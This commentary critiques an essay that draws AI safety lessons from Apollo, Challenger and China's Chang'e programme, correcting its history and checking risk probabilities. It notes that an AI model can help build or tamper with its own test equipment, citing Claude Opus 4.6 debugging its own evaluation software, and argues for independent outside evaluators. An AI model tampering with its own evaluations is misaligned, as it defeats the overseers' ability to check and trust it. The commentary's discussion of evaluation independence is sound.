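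The essay presents Apollo as more orderly than it was. NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon before testing the lander with a crew, because the lander was late, although the essay praises NASA for skipping no steps. The Soviet Union suspended crewed flights for 18 months after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1 in 1967, but the essay contrasts NASA's 20-month pause after the fatal Apollo 1 fire with a Soviet programme that it says never stopped. The Soviet Union still lost the race, so a pause may have been necessary for success but did not guarantee it.

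The lesson about independence still holds after these corrections. AI developers need it more than lunar engineers do, because a lander can't help build its own test equipment or tamper with it. According to the essay, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating the model.

The essay also proposes giving outside evaluators at least 60 working days with each frontier model. That is 84 calendar days, not much less than Raschka's estimate of the whole lag. If only one developer followed this rule, it might finish testing just as a similar model became available to download, so the essay sensibly proposes that regulators impose the rule on everyone.

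The Challenger disaster, unlike the Chang'e programme, provides a well-documented example of a mission that went ahead when it should have been stopped. Rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters had eroded on earlier flights without causing a crash, and NASA came to accept the damage. In January 1986, engineers warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers launched anyway, and all seven astronauts died. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer on the OECD's AI website, applies the physicist Richard Feynman's findings about the accident to AI.

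Feynman reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%, so the record gave almost no support to the managers' estimate. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. A developer that has released 24 models without a catastrophe has learned equally little about small risks, and arguably less, because each new model may be more dangerous than the last.

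Feynman also observed that managers under pressure to keep a schedule alter their safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". Anthropic had a logical argument when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic may have been right, but NASA's managers had plausible arguments too, which is a good reason to have such changes approved by someone who has no launch date to meet.

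The success of Chang'e 1 to 4 is also weak evidence of reliability, because a programme that loses one mission in five still has a 41% chance of four successes in a row. In April 2019, Ouyang Ziyuan, the programme's first chief scientist, told Zhao and Wang that the four missions had proved its organisation "able to avoid big mistakes", though China's largest rocket was grounded at the time, awaiting another repair.
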